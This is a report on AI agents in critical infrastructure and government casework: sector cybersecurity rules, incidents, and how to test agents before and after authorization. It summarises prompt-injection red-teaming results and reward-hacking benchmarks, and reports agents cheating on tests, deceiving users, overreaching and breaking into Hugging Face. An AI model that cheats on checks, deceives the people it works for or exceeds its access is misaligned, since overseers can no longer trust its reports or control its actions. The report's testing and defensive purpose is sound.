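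According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), NERC is also exploring a separate set of standards for cloud and other third-party systems. These could matter for agents because many run on a vendor's machines. But attacks on AI tools don't appear to be the industry's most urgent worry. They ranked 18th of 21 risks in survey results that Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability organization for Texas, presented in July.

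#### Pipelines and railways

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing security directives to major pipeline operators in 2021, after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline. It later issued similar directives to railways. The directives require operators to separate their business and control networks, restrict access, monitor for intrusions, patch systems and report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They usually expire after about a year unless TSA renews them.

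These duties would cover an agent's connections and accounts on the systems that the directives protect. They don't limit how much an agent may decide for itself. But an agent that reads email on the business network and sends commands to a compressor station creates the kind of link that the separation requirement restricts.

According to Hammer in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, federal safety rules also require pipeline operators to have a rehearsed way of running the line manually. Elsewhere, CISA only recommends this. The requirement would still apply if an operator added an agent to the control room.

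#### Water

Water utilities have the weakest federal security rules of the three sectors. Under the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, community systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to computer systems, prepare an emergency plan, and review both every five years. The law doesn't prescribe specific security controls, so a utility could list an agent as a risk and still connect it to a pump.

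Under the Biden administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). Utilities must still meet contaminant limits and follow state rules on licensed operators. A utility would be responsible for unsafe water even if an AI agent caused the problem, but these rules mostly don't cover how to secure one.

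#### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organizations in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once its final rule takes effect. CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

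According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. Many small companies would be exempt, but some would have to report because of the work they do.

The rule may not cover an agent's own mistakes. According to the National Law Review, a covered incident must jeopardize a system or its information "without lawful authority". If an attacker manipulates the water plant's agent into changing the dose, that probably qualifies when the consequences are serious. If the agent misreads the data and makes a change its account permits, the utility could argue that the change was authorized, even though the harm to customers would be the same.

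#### Where no rule applies

Mondaq reports that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations. Arizona had gone furthest by opening an inquiry and asking electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI. Commissions matter because they oversee many local distribution networks, which mostly fall outside NERC's standards.

No rule in these three sectors specifically addresses when an AI agent may operate a valve, what limits must apply to the agent, or how a utility should test it first. An operator not covered by either the CIP standards or the TSA directives may have only general safety law and voluntary advice to follow.

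Industry is trying to fill part of that gap. The power research institute EPRI has started SAFERai.power, which will define levels of autonomy and provide a toolkit for assessing risks. More than 25 organizations are taking part, including NERC, Duke Energy and Microsoft, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. The initiative could give small utilities a common test to request from vendors, but it won't bind anyone unless a regulator adopts it.

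### Deployments and incidents

Most publicly described uses of AI in infrastructure do not control equipment. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that gives the Texas grid operator's staff forecasts and real-time recommendations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on forecasting. Power generators also use AI to bid into electricity markets, plan maintenance and detect wildfires. None of these accounts describes a language-model agent operating physical equipment on its own.

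There also seems to be no public case of an infrastructure operator's own AI agent causing physical damage. This is only modestly reassuring, because few agents may have enough access to equipment to damage it, and many operators have no duty to disclose accidents involving agents.

Attackers already use AI against critical infrastructure. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone looking for data to steal broke into the business network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude, which identified an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target, analyzed the vendor's documentation and produced lists of likely passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026).

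The passwords failed, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems or that the models had invented any new industrial attack. But the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, and the model supplied knowledge that such attackers usually lack. The gateway resembles the path by which a checked proposal would enter a plant, so a utility should assume that attackers will find that path.

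Later attacks had physical effects. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that played a key role in attacks on American water systems. Sabin reports that the hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials issued precautionary boil-water advisories. The disruption was limited, and the reports don't show how much the script contributed in any particular town.

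In other cases, ordinary carelessness let attackers in. In January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a vendor's control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for at least half an hour, according to Hammer. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, hackers got into a controller that was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. Operators took it offline and ran the pumping station by hand.

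### Whether the benefits justify the risks

AI can do some infrastructure work much faster than people or older software. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reports that researchers at Argonne National Laboratory say their grid model has run calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. That figure comes from demonstration projects and measures computing speed, not how quickly operators restore power or how many mistakes they make.

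Fault diagnosis is a promising use for agents. If a pump starts to vibrate, an agent could compare the readings with past failures, search the manuals and suggest that a technician check a bearing. If the suggestion is wrong, the utility may lose an hour, provided the technician still inspects the pump before deciding it is safe to run.

The case for agents is strongest at small utilities. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and Hammer notes that most are small and have no IT department. An agent could help their staff find the right procedure or notice a slow leak. But those utilities would also have the most trouble securing an agent. When the EPA inspected water systems in 2023 and 2024, over 70 percent were violating basic cybersecurity requirements, with problems such as unchanged default passwords and shared logins.

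Automation can also create the staff shortage it was meant to relieve. Remote connections already let two people run a plant that used to need six. If a utility relies on an agent to cover for one of those two, nobody may be free to take over if the agent fails. A New York audit of utilities' AI use warned of a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive.

In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky call for federal support and hands-on help for smaller utilities. That help would do more good if it began with securing passwords and exposed controllers and having staff practice manual operation. Meanwhile, a small utility could use a diagnostic agent, as long as the agent works from exported data and the plant can run without it.

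## Testing an agent before and after it is authorized

Before a utility relies on an agent's diagnosis, or the Department of Veterans Affairs lets an agent correct addresses, someone should find out how often the agent fails. The assessors who test security controls for an authorization to operate can confirm that an agent's account can't delete logs, but that doesn't show whether the agent will change the wrong veteran's address. FedRAMP certification doesn't show this either, because it covers only the provider's side.

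A vendor's scores measure how a model performs in the vendor's own test setup. The department will run the same model with different instructions, tools and permissions, and any of these can change the result. It therefore needs to test the complete system it plans to use, on cases like its own.

### What to test

For the address agent, the department could copy its records and payments systems, fill the copies with invented veterans, and run tests like these:

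| What the department tests | How testers do it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Give the agent cases whose correct outcome they know | A wrong or missed correction |
| Difficult work | Remove a file, break a link or add a letter that contradicts another | An invented address, or a search for someone else's password |
| Planted instructions | Run the same cases with hostile text in letters and tool results | Any action the clerk didn't request |
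| Permissions | Send forbidden calls straight to the payments system | The system accepts one |
| Oversight | Set off an alarm, disconnect the monitor and order a shutdown | Nobody responds, or an old token still works |

The permissions test doesn't involve the model, so testers need to check each forbidden call only once. Any test that includes the model needs many runs because its output varies.

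The department also needs separate scores for usefulness and safety, because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a paper on building harnesses for particular models and kinds of work, reports how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. It also counts unsafe behavior in runs without attacks.

Testers should grade the final payment record and make sure the agent can't access the answers. In late 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own agent tests for cheating. In three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by finding a published solution online. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most tests, though failed attempts were much more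 common.

The department could easily make a similar mistake by testing the agent on last year's cases with today's files, which already contain the corrected addresses.

### NIST's hijacking experiments

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much a result can depend on the attacks that testers choose. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, the benchmark that researchers later used to test CaMeL. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and material the agent reads during the task contains instructions to do something harmful.

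The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting such attacks at the time. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

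Both measurements used the same model. An agency that had relied on the 11 percent figure would have underestimated its exposure to a determined attacker by a factor of about seven.

CAISI also found that success rates varied widely with the attacker's goal. Its attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, which could let an attacker break into other systems. They succeeded less often at stealing a large amount of data. An average over such different goals isn't very informative, so the department should report separate rates for goals such as redirecting payments.

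Current models resist attacks far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on every model in a later public contest run by Gray Swan. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

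The researchers then reran successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

Departments may want to borrow attacks for their own tests, but the 95 that the researchers released publicly worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. A commercial model's resistance to them is therefore very weak evidence that it is secure. CAISI has the full collection, and the researchers offer to run their complete benchmark on request.

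### The chance of at least one success

If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 1 percent and k is 500, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. One person with a script could make that many attempts by submitting 500 documents to a public comment portal.

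The formula overstates the risk in CAISI's data, as it did for the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI tested attacks with five harmful goals, which succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 percent. With p at 57 percent and k at 25, the formula gives almost exactly 100 percent.

A mixture of easy and hard goals can explain the difference. Suppose, using invented rates, that an attack works 90 percent of the time for each of three goals, 15 percent for a fourth and never for a fifth. The average success rate on the first try is 57 percent. After 25 tries, the attacker has almost certainly achieved the three easy goals and has a 98 percent chance of having achieved the fourth, but still can't achieve the fifth. The average is then 80 percent.

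The same thing seems to have happened in the public contest. Participants made about 12,000 attempts to beat Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had divided their attempts evenly and every attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, they would have beaten the model in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in 13.

Attempts also affect one another, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues found that one template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But a security team that notices the early attempts may block the rest.

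Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. An agent that failed exactly that often would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure. After only 30 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent. Even 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence if the test cases don't resemble the real ones.

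### Agents that cheat without an attacker

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how someone checks the work to get a good result without doing the work properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures it in 25 scenarios. In the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, iAfrica reports 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

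Gray Swan says the target rate should be "very close to 0%" because agents get many such opportunities to cheat in a day's work. If the opportunities were independent, a model with a 0.8 percent rate would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. For a model with a 4.1 percent rate, the chance would be more than 98 percent.

These rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 has an 11 percent chance of cheating and Grok has a 78 percent chance, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. The department should therefore test the agent with the standing instructions it will have in use.

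An agent doing office work might cheat by closing a case without sending the required letter to the old address. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The department could give its agent a checklist that the agent can mark complete without doing the checks, then count the letters that were actually sent.

Agents also act against their users' wishes outside such benchmarks. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

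### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing agents one at a time can miss problems that appear when they share work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy that test and allowed the agents to stop and report the problem instead.

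Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbors, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

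Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When the warning was about an unlabeled cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning was about an accepted one.

These results don't show that cheating will spread through every group of agents. Vaid used a single OpenAI model for most of the experiments and planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

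A department whose agents share case notes should test them together. It could plant a case in the notes that is marked complete even though one agent closed it without sending a required letter, then see whether the other agents start skipping the letter too. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Here, the system could check the mailroom's records for the letter before marking a case complete.

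### From test scores to an agency's own work

Public scores can help an agency reject a weak model, but they are poor predictors of how often a model will fail in actual use. Participants in Gray Swan's contest could see the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker usually can't. They also had only one turn to steer the agent, while a real attacker might send several letters over a month. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments.

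Tests for cheating have a different limitation. Their designers deliberately give the agent shortcuts, but ordinary casework may offer fewer shortcuts, or ones the designers did not anticipate.

Model rankings probably carry over to real work better than the exact rates. Gray Swan's tracker and CheatBench both place Claude models among the more honest and Grok among the worst. But even rankings can change with the task. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

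Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so an agency should keep checking an agent's real work after it passes.

### Why a pass expires

A test result applies to one version of the system. These changes can make it out of date:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | The new version follows more of the instructions it finds in letters | Everything that involves the model |
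| The department adds an email tool | Planted text that used to do nothing can now get the agent to send out a file | Planted instructions and permissions |
| The agent may now change bank accounts | An ordinary mistake can cost a veteran a month's income | Ordinary and difficult work, permissions and oversight |
| Someone publishes a new attack | The system is less secure although the department changed nothing | Planted instructions |

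New attacks appear often enough that Gray Swan keeps repeating its contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. (It also gives CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

The department can ask its vendor to keep the old version of a model available until the new one passes testing. It can also run a small set of tests every night to detect changes the vendor didn't announce.

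Small differences between versions are hard to interpret. If the old model failed 6 of 300 cases and the new one fails 12, the failure rate has doubled, but chance could easily produce that difference. Before concluding that the update caused the increase, testers should run more cases and read the ones where the two versions' results differ.

### Widening access in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access gradually. For the address agent, the department might use these stages, with thresholds that suit its own risks:

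| Stage | What the agent can do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Work on invented veterans | 3,000 runs without a forbidden action |
| Shadow | Read real cases and propose corrections that nobody uses | No more errors than clerks make on the same 3,000 cases |
| Approval | Propose corrections to a clerk | Clerks catch nearly all the errors that testers plant |
| One office | Correct addresses after a three-day delay | Three months without an unexplained change |
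| All offices | The same | No further stage, but staff still check a weekly sample |

If clerks handle 200 such cases a day, the shadow stage takes 15 working days. During this stage, the department can see how the agent handles real letters while nobody depends on its answers. But attackers gain nothing by steering an agent whose proposals nobody uses, so the stage provides little evidence about attacks. The department therefore has to keep running its own attacks at every later stage.

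The department should also decide in advance what will make it withdraw the agent's access. For example, it could return the agent to making proposals if the agent tries to change a file outside its task, or if the weekly sample contains more errors than clerks usually make. It could do the same after an unannounced change to the model, until it has retested the model.

Once an office depends on the agent, its manager will be tempted to excuse a week of poor results, so someone outside the project should have the authority to withdraw the agent's access.

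### Outside testers

The team that built an agent tends to test for problems it has already thought of, and it usually wants to launch on time. Outsiders are more likely to try something unexpected. In Gray Swan's contest, four people each found a family of closely related attacks that worked across several scenarios.

Such testing can be fairly inexpensive. The contest's $40,000 in prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, though building and running it cost extra. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan is also running a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that customers use. The department could offer prizes for attacks on its test copy, which contains no real veterans' data.

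Government testing of models doesn't replace an organization's tests of its own agent. In May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased. Those evaluations focus on national security, and developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards so that CAISI can measure what the models can do. The evaluations don't test how a particular department has connected a model to its payments system.

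Outside evaluators need enough time and access to find problems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside investigators worked at the company for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A department that hires testers should give them the agent's full logs and let them publish their findings, or at least report those findings to its inspector general.

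An agency should also ask who else pays its evaluators. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but the company also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

The summer's break-ins began as tests, so the department has to contain its own tests. Before attacking the agent, testers should confirm that the copy has no connection to the live payments system and that none of its passwords work there.
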